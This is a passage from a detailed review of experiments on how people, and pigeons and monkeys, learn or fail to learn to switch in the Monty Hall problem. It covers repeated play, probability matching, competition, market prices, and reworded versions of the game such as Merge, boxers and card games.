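Saenen and colleagues concluded in the review that experimenters can fairly easily get more people to switch but rarely get anyone to understand the problem. People may come to feel that switching is better without knowing why. The reviewers argue that people can go wrong at each stage, from grasping the initial chances to remembering earlier results, so removing one obstacle leaves others. They urge researchers to record both people's choices and the probabilities they state.

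The review also warns against treating a correct probability as understanding, since a person can know that the chances are 1/3 and 2/3 without knowing why. This matters most when someone has just told the subjects the answer. *Helping Students Understand Posterior Probabilities* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised experiment in which Flemish pupils aged 16 to 19 had 20 minutes with a computer program. The program let some pupils play the game with 3 and 20 doors, some read a step-by-step explanation of the answer, and some do both. A control group did neither before the final test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the standard problem in that test.

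| Group | Said switching was best | Correct chance for staying | Correct chance for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (28 pupils) | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Playing only (38) | 68% | 40% | 21% |
| Explanation only (34) | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| Both (35) | 94% | 79% | 62% |

Pupils who played the game without an explanation showed the usual gap between choices and stated probabilities. Before using the program, 11% of them had said switching was best, and 8% had given the correct chance of winning by switching. The 68% who chose switching afterwards could also have answered that the choice did not matter, so they did not have to pick between options they considered equal. The gap nearly closed among pupils who received an explanation, and adding play to the explanation did not make correct probabilities more common.

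Saenen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these pupils may have copied the figures they had just read. They also set a problem with six doors, in which the player picks two, the host opens three losing doors and the player may switch to the remaining door. In the group that had only read the explanation, 74% gave the correct chance for switching, compared with 19% of those who had only played. But the correct answers are again 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, so pupils could have carried them over from the standard problem. A version with different answers would have been a better test.

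Later work has done more to explain people's stated probabilities than their choices. Wilcox argues that people neglect likelihoods they already know. If so, hundreds of rounds would probably not correct these probabilities, because players can learn from the results how often switching wins without learning that the host's constraints are the reason.

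## Repeated play, feedback, money and competition

Practice makes most players switch more often, but they may be learning only a rewarded habit, without changing their beliefs about the doors. Herbranson and Schroeder gave the game to pigeons to test how much habit alone could increase switching.

### Pigeons in a three-key game

Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, built a version of the game without words. Three keys lit up white, and a hungry pigeon pecked one. All the keys went dark for a second while the computer disabled a losing key that the bird had not pecked. The remaining two keys then lit up green, and pecking the right one gave the bird about three seconds of grain. As in the standard game, switching won two times in three.

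Another six birds played a reversed game, in which the computer placed the prize after the first peck so that staying won two times in three. Twelve students played 200 rounds of one game or the other on a touch screen, with no story about doors and no mention of staying or switching. The table compares the pigeons' first and last days with the students' first and last 50 rounds.

| Players | Better choice | Switch rate at the start | Switch rate at the end |
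|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pigeons | Switching | 36% | 96% |
| 6 students | Switching | 57% | 66% |
| 6 pigeons | Staying | 30% | 4% |
| 6 students | Staying | 30% | 28% |

On the last day of the standard game, every pigeon switched at least 93% of the time. Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that people try to work out the odds in advance and get them wrong, while pigeons keep track of results. They compare the birds with the mathematician Paul Erdős, who rejected his colleagues' explanations of the puzzle and accepted the answer only after seeing a computer simulation.

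The comparison is unfair to the students, though. The birds played for 30 days, with 100 rounds on most days, and took about 25 days, or more than 2,000 rounds, to settle. The students played only 200 rounds. They changed little over the last 150, but nobody knows what they would have done after 2,000.

In Herbranson and Schroeder's last experiment, the computer disabled an unpecked key at random, even if it held the prize, so staying and switching each won one time in three. After 30 days, one of six new pigeons switched every time, one switched in 40% of rounds, and the other four hardly ever switched. Herbranson and Schroeder attribute these differences to early luck. A bird that happened to win by switching then switched more often, and so got more of its grain that way. The first bird's habit was as strong as any in the standard game, although switching gave it no advantage. Consistent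 switching by a single player is therefore weak evidence that the player has noticed that switching wins more often.

### Monkeys, rats and students with no instructions

Watzek and colleagues gave a similar wordless game to 24 capuchin monkeys, seven rhesus macaques and 100 students. The players chose among three or eight circles on a screen, and a dark border marked their first pick. The monkeys played 500 rounds with three circles and 500 with eight, while most of the students played nearly 500 rounds with only one of those numbers. All three species learned to switch at high rates, and the students did so slightly sooner and more often than the monkeys. The 100 students did not show the failure that Herbranson and Schroeder found with six.

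Other comparisons fall in between. Watzek and colleagues describe an experiment by Klein and others in which only three of seven macaques and five of 15 people settled on switching. In another, by Mazur and Kahlbaugh, pigeons and students both ended up switching about 70% of the time. Southern and colleagues report a study in which rats performed much like pigeons.

Watzek and colleagues suspect that instructions make people less likely to learn to always switch. Mazur and Kahlbaugh had told their students that the best strategy wins about 67% of rounds, which might have led them to look for a cleverer strategy than always switching. But Herbranson and Schroeder told their students almost nothing, and those students still ended up switching in only about two-thirds of rounds. The border around the first pick may have helped Watzek's players by making clear that the two choices belonged to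 the same round.

Animal results are also a poor test of psychologists' explanations for why people stay. People switch more when somebody else makes the first pick, which fits the idea that they are attached to their own choice. In an experiment with 14 pigeons, the birds that made their own first pick were switching in 74% of rounds by the end, but those whose first key was chosen by the computer switched in only 53%. The second group had favourite keys and chose them whenever they could, which won half the time and seems to have hidden the advantage of switching.

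After the computer task, Watzek and colleagues gave their students the standard puzzle on paper. Of the 162 who had not met it before, 32 (about 20%) switched, and the rate was similar whether they had just played the game or done an unrelated task. About 28% of both switchers and stayers wrote that the chances were equal, but 38.5% of stayers said they had relied on intuition, compared with only 9% of switchers.

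After hundreds of rounds, these students had therefore learned to switch in the on-screen game without changing how they judged the puzzle. They may not have recognised the two as the same game, since the on-screen version used circles and had no host or doors. Learning does carry over between versions that look alike. Southern and colleagues had students play 20 rounds with three squares, 20 with eight and another 20 with three. Switching rose modestly in the middle rounds and stayed higher afterwards.

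### Probability matching and mixed groups

Probability matching is the usual explanation for a switch rate that stops near two-thirds. Southern and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which people guess whether a green or a red light will come on next. Green comes on 75% of the time. Someone who always guesses green is right 75% of the time, but many people guess green in only about three trials out of four, which makes them right in

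0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of trials. In the Monty Hall game, a matcher switches in two rounds out of three and wins 5/9 of them, or 56%, instead of 67%. Saenen and colleagues suggest that matchers may believe there is some way to win every round and keep looking for it. To match, a player needs a sense of how often switching wins, so matching is evidence of learning. It is not evidence of understanding the host.

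Herbranson and Schroeder thought matching described their students well, because the final averages of 66% and 28% were close to the chances of winning by switching in the two games, 67% and 33%. But averages can hide very different groups, as they may in Granberg and Brown's experiment. The table shows three imaginary groups that each play 50 rounds of the standard game.

| Group | Average switch rate | Rounds won | Standard deviation of individual switch rates |
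|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches in two rounds out of three, at random | 67% | 56% | 7 points |
| Half always switch, half switch in one round out of three | 67% | 56% | 34 points |
| Two-thirds always switch, one-third never do | 67% | 56% | 47 points |

Only the first group are matchers, but all three groups win equally often, so researchers can't tell them apart by switch rate or earnings.

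The spread of individual switch rates can distinguish a group of matchers from a group whose members switch at different rates. Herbranson and Schroeder's confidence interval for the last 50 rounds of the standard game implies a standard deviation of about 20 points among the six students, whereas six matchers would have a standard deviation of only about seven. At least some of these students must have switched at rates well above or below two-thirds, so the group average doesn't describe them well. According to Saenen and colleagues, several studies don't report switch rates in enough detail to check for matching, and direct evidence would require each subject's own record.

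### Gradual learning and sudden switches

Chen and Wang (2010), in *Epiphany Learning for Bayesian Updating*, examined individual records. In their game, one of the three doors was transparent and visibly empty, so the other two each had a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize. The player picked one of those two. If the host then opened the transparent door, switching won two times in three, because the host always opened it when the first pick was wrong but only half the time when the pick was right. A player who followed the "no change" principle, which gives the right advice in the standard game, would still put the first door's chance at 1/2 and see no reason to switch.

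Forty-three students at National Taiwan University played 30 rounds for about 30 US cents a win. In the rounds where the host opened the transparent door, their average switch rate rose from under 40% to about 60%. Chen and Wang suspected that this seemingly gradual rise came from sudden changes by different students at different times. They fitted two models to each student's choices. In the "epiphany" model, the student mostly stays until some round and mostly switches from then on. In the reinforcement model, a win makes the student more likely to repeat the choice that won. The epiphany model fitted better for more than 90% of the students.

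The turning points came after 17.65 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 12.25. If they had been spread evenly over the 30 rounds, the standard deviation would have been about 8.7. The larger figure suggests that many students either switched almost from the start or had hardly begun switching by the end. That pattern looks more like a mixed group than a group of matchers.

The epiphany model should be treated with caution because it assigns a turning point to every student, even one who switched at a steady 60% throughout. It was also compared with a weak alternative, a reinforcement model that learned only from the choice the student had made. Each result also showed the students what the other door would have paid, and a gradual model that used this information might have fitted better.

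Even if the change was sudden, it rarely came from understanding the probabilities. Only three of the 43 gave the correct chances of winning by staying and by switching when asked afterwards. In a second group, which began with 15 rounds of a 100-door game, nine of 39 did so, although the group went on to switch in about 80% of its three-door rounds.

### Why losses after switching loom large

What players learn from feedback depends on how they interpret their losses. In *Learning Inhibition in the Monty Hall Problem* (Petrocelli and Harris, 2011), students played 60 rounds and wrote down their thoughts after losing. They wrote more "if only" thoughts after losing by switching than after losing by staying, and at the end of the game they greatly overestimated how often they had lost by switching. Saenen and colleagues explain that a thought such as "if I had stayed, I would have won" encourages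 players to stay in the next round, even though switching wins more often.

Some of this may be self-justification, since the estimates came after the game, and a player who had mostly stayed had a reason to remember switching as a bad bet. But a bias of this kind could also slow learning, and arithmetic shows how. A player who switches in a share s of the rounds loses s/3 of all rounds by switching and 2(1 − s)/3 by staying. These are equal when s is 2/3, so over 60 rounds, 40 switches and 20 stays produce about 13 losses each.

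A player who compares the number of losses from switching and staying, without allowing for how often they chose each, would therefore judge the two equally good at a switch rate of two-thirds. This player would look like a probability matcher without trying to match probabilities. If each loss after switching counted double in memory, the two would seem equally good at a switch rate of 1/2. Herbranson and Schroeder put the plateau in Granberg and Brown's experiment at about half.

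False memory cannot be the only obstacle, since Hirao's students stopped near two-thirds even with a running table of their results on the screen.

### Higher stakes and other people

Palacios-Huerta found that stakes, ability and contact with other players all mattered in Friedman's game. The abler students were more likely to choose correctly at the start and learned faster in the early rounds, but contact with others helped the less able students more. This may be partly because the abler students had less left to learn, but it is also what one would expect if students who had worked out the answer passed it on.

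Tyran and Slembeck (2004), in *Do institutions promote rationality?*, separated the effect of talking from the effect of competing. According to Saenen and colleagues, 93 students played 40 rounds, either alone or in groups of three who could discuss the game. Pay depended either on their own wins or on how they did relative to others. Switching was most common in groups that could talk and had to compete. Tyran and Slembeck conclude that communication and competition can entirely eliminate the failure to switch. Saenen and colleagues point out that no study in their review, including this one, found subjects switching in every round. Both claims can be right if nearly always switching counts as eliminating the failure. Chen and Wang (2010) report that in earlier studies, switch rates reached 70% or more only with group competition or a financial market.

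Staying reduces earnings much more when pay depends on beating an opponent. When each win earns a fixed amount, a player who always stays makes half as much on average as one who always switches. If the two compete over 40 rounds and only the one with more wins is paid, the player who stays will tie or win less than once in 500 contests. Someone who ignored losing a few cents per round might notice losing the whole contest.

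Talking can work without anybody learning from results. Suppose one person in five understands the game and can persuade two partners. The chance that a random group of three includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

so the share of players who switch would rise from 20% to 49% before anyone had seen an outcome. The other two members might be convinced by the argument or merely defer to a confident partner. Tyran and Slembeck recorded choices and not probabilities, so their experiment can't show which.

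### Do market prices repeat the mistake?

Economists also care whether people learn to switch because, if enough traders misjudge a probability, the price of anything whose value depends on it may be wrong. Kluger and Wyatt (2004), in *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?*, compared subjects' individual judgments in the Monty Hall problem with the prices they set when trading. When every subject in a group misjudged the odds, market prices reflected the error. Two unbiased subjects competing with each other were enough to bring prices to the correct level. In some of these markets, only a third of the traders had judged the odds correctly on their own.

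The price gets close to the asset's true value only when at least two traders know the correct odds. Suppose an asset pays $30 if the prize is behind the door the player could switch to. Traders who think the odds are equal value it at $15, and a trader who knows the correct odds values it at $20. If only one trader knows the odds, that trader can outbid everyone else by offering slightly more than $15 and has no reason to offer more. A second such trader would be willing to pay up to $20, so the two bid the price up close to $20, even if the other traders learn nothing.

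A correct price is therefore weak evidence of what most traders believe. An incorrect price is more informative because it suggests that there were few unbiased traders or that they lacked the money to move the market.

In *Financial Engineering and Rationality*, Kluger and Friedman (2010) designed two assets with the Monty Hall problem built into them as a teaching device, and each subject valued one. The paper reports that most subjects understood the anomaly by the end, and that the average valuation was very close to the asset's true expected value.

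A valuation measures what a subject thinks the gamble is worth, but the average can mislead. If half of the subjects valued the $30 asset at $15 and half at $25, the average would be the correct $20 even though every subject was wrong. Subjects may also have learned the right price by watching what the asset paid.

### The game as a classroom exercise

Economics instructors can run the experiment in a lesson with playing cards, record sheets and class points as the reward. It works in small groups or with the whole class, even with only ten students. A practice round helps because students occasionally misunderstand their roles. In the first part, every student earns points at the same rate. In the second, students are ranked by rounds won, and those ranked higher earn more points per win. Instructors can let students hear each other's choices from the start, or add this later to show how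 people learn from one another.

According to its designers, the exercise often produces average switch rates of 40% to 50% in the first part and close to 100% in the final rounds of the second. They describe lower rates as typical of laboratory studies of the basic game, where often fewer than 20% switch at first and the rate rarely goes much above 75% even at the end.

The contrast makes a good lesson on how rules and incentives affect behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the effect of competition. The same students play both parts in the same order, so practice may account for some of the rise. Students who see classmates switching can also copy them without thinking about the host. To separate competition from practice, an instructor could pay half the class by rank from the first round and the other half at a fixed rate throughout.

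## Changing one feature of the game at a time

The classroom exercise changes competition and practice together. Changing one feature at a time lets an experimenter tell whether that feature matters. If people stay because they are attached to the door they chose, they should switch more often when a die chooses it for them. If they are wary of a host who knows where the prize is, they should switch more often when he doesn't know. If they can't work out what the opened door implies, they should switch more often when somebody works it out for them.

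James and colleagues tested these predictions and several others in their 2018 experiment with 77 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played three blocks of ten rounds. The first and last blocks used one version of the game, and the middle block used another.

### Ten versions of one game

The game used three colours instead of doors. In the original version, the conductor (the person running the game) rolled a die under a cup and looked at the result. The student named a colour, and the conductor announced a losing colour other than the student's. The student then kept the first colour or switched to the remaining one.

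James and colleagues' most important change was to the offer. In the versions they call "Merge", instead of announcing a losing colour, the conductor told the student that switching would win if the die showed either of the two colours the student did not hold. A student who held blue and switched would win on red or yellow. Staying still won one time in three and switching two times in three, but the student no longer had to infer this from an announcement. The conductor no longer had to know the result, so the die could be rolled even after the student's final decision.

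The table shows all ten versions. Each student played two of them.

| Offer | Who chose the first colour | When the die rolled | Conductor knew the result before the offer | Students | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing colour announced (original game) | Student | Before the first colour | Yes | 27 | 44.6% |
| Losing colour announced | Second die | Before the first colour | Yes | 10 | 38.0% |
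| Losing colour announced | Second die | Before the offer | Yes | 10 | 60.7% |
| Losing colour announced | Student | Before the offer | Yes | 10 | 56.0% |
| Merge | Student | Before the first colour | Yes | 8 | 91.7% |
| Merge | Second die | Before the first colour | Yes | 15 | 81.8% |
| Merge | Second die | Before the offer | Yes | 29 | 86.5% |
| Merge | Second die | Before the offer | No | 22 | 77.6% |
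| Merge | Second die | After the final decision | No | 13 | 80.0% |
| Merge | Student | After the final decision | No | 9 | 90.0% |

Adding only Merge to the original game raised the switching rate from 44.6% to 91.7%. Only eight students played that version, but the other five Merge versions had rates of 78% to 90%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a regression on all the decisions, Merge added 44 percentage points to the switching rate. Students in the Merge versions were already switching 70% to 90% of the time in the first block of ten rounds.

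James and colleagues also estimated the rate each student was approaching in the last ten rounds. The median estimate was 100% in the Merge versions and 50% in the original game.

### Who picks, who knows and when the die rolls

Letting a second die choose the student's first colour had no significant effect on switching. Four pairs of versions differ only in this respect. In three, students with a random colour switched 7 to 10 points less often than students who had chosen their own, and in the fourth they switched 5 points more often. If attachment to their own choice kept students from switching, those with a random colour should have switched more often. The result also conflicts with Stibel's experiments, in which half of the subjects switched in the three-box game once they no longer made a first pick.

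The experiment was not a strong test of attachment, though. Most of the decisions came from Merge versions, where a student can see that switching wins twice as often, so only a very strong attachment would make them stay. Attachment should matter most to students who think the odds are equal, who are probably common only in the four versions without Merge. Three of those versions had ten students each, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

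The conductor's ignorance of the result made no significant difference either, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people were wary of an informed host.

The timing of the die roll seemed to matter somewhat more. In the original game, the die is rolled to decide the winning colour before the student names one. When it was rolled once the student had a first colour but before the offer to switch, switching rose from 44.6% to 56.0% among students who chose their own colour, and from 38.0% to 60.7% among those given a random one. James and colleagues suggest that students may take the announcement of a losing colour as confirming their guess if that guess was already right or wrong when they made it. Alternatively, a roll in the middle of the round may prompt them to think again.

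The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. If each decision counts separately, both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.0002). But a student's ten decisions are not independent, since a student who always stays adds ten stays to the count. When James and colleagues compared each student's switch rate and pooled the two pairs, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Their regressions do suggest that an early roll slows the rise in switching, by about half a percentage point per round in one estimate. Rolling the die after the final decision made no clear difference.

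The time of the roll does not affect the odds, so a student who understood the game would ignore it. If the effect is real, it comes from how students picture the game, and an experimenter who wants to compare results with earlier ones should say when the prize is placed.

James and colleagues also looked for probability matching. They ruled it out for 28 of the 77 students, who switched much more often than two-thirds of the time. Another 28 had switch rates compatible with both 50% and 66.7%, because 15 to 20 switches in 30 rounds would fit either figure. The test also combines rounds from two versions of the game, so a student who always switched in 20 rounds with Merge and never switched in ten rounds of the original would switch in exactly two-thirds of all rounds and look like a probability matcher.

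### What Merge leaves out

James and colleagues conclude that people stay because they fail to update their beliefs correctly, specifically because they don't add together the chances of the two places they did not pick. The data support part of this. Students in Merge rounds still had a first colour to give up and could still regret losing by switching, yet they switched in 84% of all Merge rounds. Attachment to the first choice and fear of regret therefore can't be enough on their own to keep switching below 50%.

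But the feelings may still determine the choice of someone who believes the odds are equal, and Merge makes that belief much harder to hold. It removes the need for an inference rather than helping students make one. In the original game, a student has to infer something from the announcement of a losing colour. A Merge round has no announcement, so the student only has to see that two colours are better than one.

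Playing Merge rounds improved students' play in the original game only a little, if at all. Students who played the original game before and after a block of Merge rounds switched no more often the second time. Students who played Merge first and then ten rounds of the original game switched more often, at 58.5%, and their switching rose over those ten rounds. This suggests some learning, but the rate was still far below those that students reached in Merge rounds.

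Merge also removes several possible obstacles at once. A student might misunderstand the conductor's rule, disbelieve it, or, as Wilcox found, know the likelihoods and not use them. Merge would help in all three cases, so the result alone doesn't show whether students reasoned badly or doubted the protocol. The rest of the procedure is better evidence against such doubts, because the conductor rolled a real die in front of the students, and they trusted an ignorant conductor no more than an informed one.

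James and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their evidence of failed updating is indirect. A student who stayed in the original game may have thought the odds were equal or that the first colour was more likely to win. Staying in Merge rounds is even harder to interpret, because students may have been attached to their colour or may have thought that two colours together had only a 1/2 chance, as many undergraduates do with two cards.

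James and colleagues explain the correct answer by saying that the first colour keeps its 1/3 because the rules "sequester" it, meaning that the conductor may not announce it. This explanation is also open to the criticism that Fallis and Lewis make of textbooks. A blind host can't open the player's door either, yet equal odds are correct in that game.

The difference matters in James and colleagues' medical example. A patient has one of three equally likely illnesses, and the doctor can test for only two of them. Negative results come back sooner than positive ones, so the first result to arrive is always negative. The untested illness keeps its probability of 1/3, but James and colleagues expect that most people, and probably most doctors, would say 1/2. If the two results instead arrive in random order and the first happens to be negative, 1/2 is correct, even though the doctor still can't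 test for the third illness. James and colleagues state the condition about timing, but their explanation doesn't use it, and a decision aid built on "sequestering" alone would give the doctor the wrong number in this second case.

### A similar offer with a weaker result

Morone and Fiore (2008), in *Monty Hall's Three Doors for Dummies*, made almost the same change and got a much smaller effect. Sixty students at the University of Bari, 20 in each of three groups, played two practice rounds and then ten rounds on a computer for half a euro a win. The control group played the standard game. The second group played the "for dummies" game, the choice described earlier between one door and two, with no door opened. The third group saw an empty door opened and then chose between their own door and the other two, including the open one.

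| Game | Offer after the first pick | Switch rate | Students who always switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The other closed door | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Intermediate | The other closed door and the open, empty one | 45.5% | 1 of 20 |
| For dummies | Both other doors, still closed | 58.0% | 7 of 20 |

The switching rate in the "for dummies" game reached 75% in the last round, but three students never switched. With 20 students who differed this much, chance could move the average by roughly 17 points either way, which is not enough to explain the difference from the 84% in the Merge rounds.

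Several differences between the two experiments might explain why the improvement differed in size. The conductor in Santa Cruz told students which colours would win if they switched, while students in Bari were told only that they could stick with their card or choose both remaining cards. In Santa Cruz, a person also rolled a real die in front of the students, while those in Bari had to trust a program. Nobody has tested which difference matters. But if the size of the improvement depends this much on the wording and setting, the 47-point jump in Santa Cruz is a poor measure of how much of the usual error comes from failed updating.

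The intermediate game is the most informative of the three. It offers the same two doors as the "for dummies" game, with the same chance of winning, yet students accepted hardly more often than the control group accepted an offer of one door. Once they could see that one of the offered doors was empty, they seem to have compared only the two closed doors, as they would in a new game. So offering two doors helps mainly when the player does not yet know which of them is empty.

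Morone and Fiore interpret the result differently. They argue that the "for dummies" game requires no updating, so everyone should have switched if failed updating were the main cause of staying. They favour status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, as the explanation. This fits the three students who never switched, but the argument assumes that every student saw that two doors are twice as good as one, and nobody asked them whether they did. Morone and Fiore propose a further game in which students choose between one door and two without making a first pick. A student who took the single door in that game would have no earlier choice to be attached to, so they would have either a false belief about the chances or no interest in winning.

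In their regression, students who had switched and won in the previous round were 35 percentage points more likely to switch than students who had stayed, and those who had switched and lost were 27 points more likely. Both figures include the effect of habit, since some people habitually switch and others habitually stay, which is why even losing seems to encourage switching. The effect of the win itself is closer to the eight-point difference between the two figures.

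### Boxers instead of doors

Other researchers kept the inference in the game but tried to make it easier. In experiments from 2004 by Bruce Burns and Marieke Wieth, as Saenen and colleagues describe them, the player bets on one of three boxers. The other two fight, and the player may then move the bet to the winner. If the player's boxer is not the best of the three, the best one is in the ring and wins. This happens two times in three, so moving the bet wins as often as switching doors.

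Burns and Wieth think the door game is hard because people miss its causal structure. Two independent causes, the player's pick and the location of the prize, together determine which door the host opens. An effect with two causes is called a collider, and learning about the effect makes each cause informative about the other. For example, if a car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely, even though fuel doesn't affect the battery. The same structure is easier to see when the player picks one of three boxers and the other two fight, because the winner has passed a test that the player's boxer hasn't taken.

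The boxing version raised switching considerably. Tubau and colleagues report that about half of the participants switched in the best of these versions, but fewer than 20% gave the correct chances of winning. According to Burns, most participants said 50% even in the variation where 51% saw that it was better to switch. In the standard version, only 2% gave the correct percentage.

The boxing story has no host, which removes any worry that the offer to switch is a trap. This may account for part of the rise in switching, and it also means that distrust of a host can't explain why some participants still said 50%. Participants who gave 50% to both the winner and their own boxer were making a mistake in reasoning, however often the best boxer loses. If he lost one fight in four, the chance that the winner is the best of the three would be 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/2, so 50% for the winner alone could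 be a sound answer. But the player's own boxer would still have a 1/3 chance, and the loser of the fight would have the remaining 1/6.

The evidence conflicts on whether people who understand an easier version of the game still understand it when they return to three doors. Burns and Wieth found that training on the collider principle improved performance on the standard puzzle. The economist Josh Miller later suggested a similar story. A commenter on *Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, doubted that the popular 100-door version helps, saying that people accept it but then find the three-door game paradoxical again. However, in *A Modified Monty Hall Problem*, Chen and Wang (2020) found that students who had first played with 100 doors did better with three than students who had only played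 with three.

### The host's side of the game

In 2003, Krauss and Wang, in *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, rewrote the puzzle with four changes that they hoped would guide people's intuition:

1. The reader takes the view of the host, who knows where the car is, instead of the player's.
2. The text says that the host opens a door with a goat behind it, but not which door.
3. The reader goes through the possible arrangements of the car and the goats.
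4. The question asks for a frequency, such as the number of cases out of three in which the player would win, instead of a probability.

An explanation counted as correct only if the participant both stated the 2/3 probability of winning by switching and derived it in an understandable way. Of the 67 German university students who read an ordinary version, 3% gave a correct explanation, compared with 38% of the 34 who read the version with all four changes. Half of the second group saw that switching was better.

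One replication has found the effect, in a weaker form. *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang* describes a 2018 attempt by Wilcox that left only 19 usable participants, none of whom gave a correct explanation. The paper's own replication, by Bendix Kemmann in 2024, kept 75 online participants. The difference in correct explanations was only just statistically significant, and about as large as a difference between 3% and 18%.

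One group of students read all four changes together, so we can't tell from their answers which change worked. Leaving out the door's number was not enough on its own, because few students in a third group that got only that change justified switching correctly. Tubau and colleagues point out that these participants did not make the first pick themselves, so they had less reason to stick with it.

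Of these changes, having readers imagine themselves as the host bears most directly on the protocol objection. A reader who has to open a losing door finds that the host sometimes has a choice of doors and sometimes has none. Some readers may have missed or doubted the host's rule in the ordinary version, and they do better because the protocol is clearer. But Wilcox's participants could state how the host would behave and still went wrong, so a clearer rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Taking the host's view probably also gets people to use what they know about the host's behavior.

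Leaving out the number of the door the host opens changes the mathematical question to how often switching wins over all games. As with the drawings that Bruckmaier and colleagues gave their students, people can answer this question correctly by counting arrangements, so a correct answer doesn't show that they could revise a belief after seeing a particular door open.

*Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer* compared a plain statement of the solution with a guided diagram and simulated rounds of the game. Both the diagram and the simulation left people more convinced than the plain statement did. The plain statement was least convincing to people who were good with numbers and people who scored well on tests of reflective thinking. They may want a reason before they give up the belief that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, and a table of wins and losses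 from repeated play doesn't give them one.

### Listing the possibilities

Tubau and Alonso (2003), in *Overcoming illusory inferences in a probabilistic counterintuitive problem*, used a two-person card game in which John must show Mary a card that isn't the ace. In their third experiment, 60 students answered on paper. One group read the standard puzzle, another read the card game, and a third read the card game and also had to state the possible ways for each player to hold the ace. Tubau and Alonso report the share of each group that correctly justified switching.

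| Version | Correct justification for switching |
|---|---|
| Standard puzzle | 0% |
| Card game between two players | 25% |
| Card game, with the possibilities listed by the student | 60% |

With about 20 students in each group, the difference between the standard puzzle and the card game is about five students, and the difference between the card game and the listed possibilities is about seven. These numbers are small, but the measure was strict. Students who thought the odds were equal could answer that they had no preference, and switching without a good reason didn't count.

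The card game results do not fit well with the view that people stay because they distrust the host. The player who shows the card is an opponent who wins if the other loses, so a wary student has more reason to refuse the offer to switch than in the game-show version. Students' justifications improved anyway. Tubau and Alonso also had pairs of students play the game with real cards, and the advantage over the standard puzzle did not depend on which role a student had.

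The improvement also supports the claim that people answer wrongly partly because they have a poor grasp of the initial chances. Students who write down the ace's possible positions have to notice that it is more often among the opponent's two cards than it is the single card. Other help has had less effect. When Maja added a sentence of help and a repeated question to the same card game, the share of correct answers rose only slightly.

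In later work, Tubau explained the game by describing six rounds. In two, the opponent, John, holds the ace and the 7, and shows the 7. In two he holds the ace and the 8, and shows the 8. In the other two he holds the 7 and the 8, and shows each once. John therefore shows the 7 three times, and in two of those he is hiding the ace. Students did better with these six concrete rounds than with an explanation that used "always" and "half of the times", while a diagram made no difference.

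Unlike Krauss and Wang's three arrangements, the list of six rounds records which card John shows, so it also gives the right answer when he has other habits. If John always shows the 7 when he holds the 7 and the 8, he shows it in four of the six rounds. He holds the ace in two of those four, so the odds are equal. A student using the three arrangements would still say 2/3. But in Krauss and Wang's last experiment, students who saw three arrangements gave more correct answers than students who saw six. Tubau and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the question asked for a number out of three, so students who saw six arrangements had to convert their answer.

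### An empty box that stays on the screen

Howard, Lambdin and Datteri changed only what players saw after the host's move. In their experiment, which Saenen and colleagues review, 108 students played 23 rounds on a computer, with the number of boxes going from three to 25. For one group, the losing boxes stayed on the screen, labeled "empty". For another, they vanished. They also vanished for the last two groups, but one of the two remaining boxes then grew larger. In one group it was the student's own box, and in the other it was the box the student hadn't chosen.

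Students switched most often when the losing boxes stayed in view and least often when they vanished. The two groups with an enlarged box fell in between.

Every group had the same odds and the same computer rule, so doubt about the host can't easily explain why the display mattered. The result fits the account by Saenen and colleagues, who connect it to updating as Baratgin and Politzer define it. When a box disappears, two boxes are left and the player treats the choice as a new game. A box marked "empty" reminds the player that there were more boxes at the start and that something removed them from consideration.

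The enlarged boxes show that this reminder can increase switching even when students don't understand the probabilities. If students had taken a box's size to represent its probability, enlarging their own box should have made them stay, but they switched more, as they did when the other box was enlarged. Perhaps any visible trace of the missing boxes makes people less sure that nothing has changed. The number of boxes may also have helped, because 23 boxes marked "empty" make it easier to see how unlikely the first pick was to be right than a single one does.

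Howard and colleagues recorded only choices, so their data can't show whether the display improved anyone's reasoning. Tubau and colleagues doubt that it did, since most of Stibel's switchers still gave a probability of 1/2 with 98 of 100 boxes open. Students who thought the odds were equal may just have become more willing to try the other box. Asking each group for probabilities would help distinguish these explanations and would take only a trivial change to the program.
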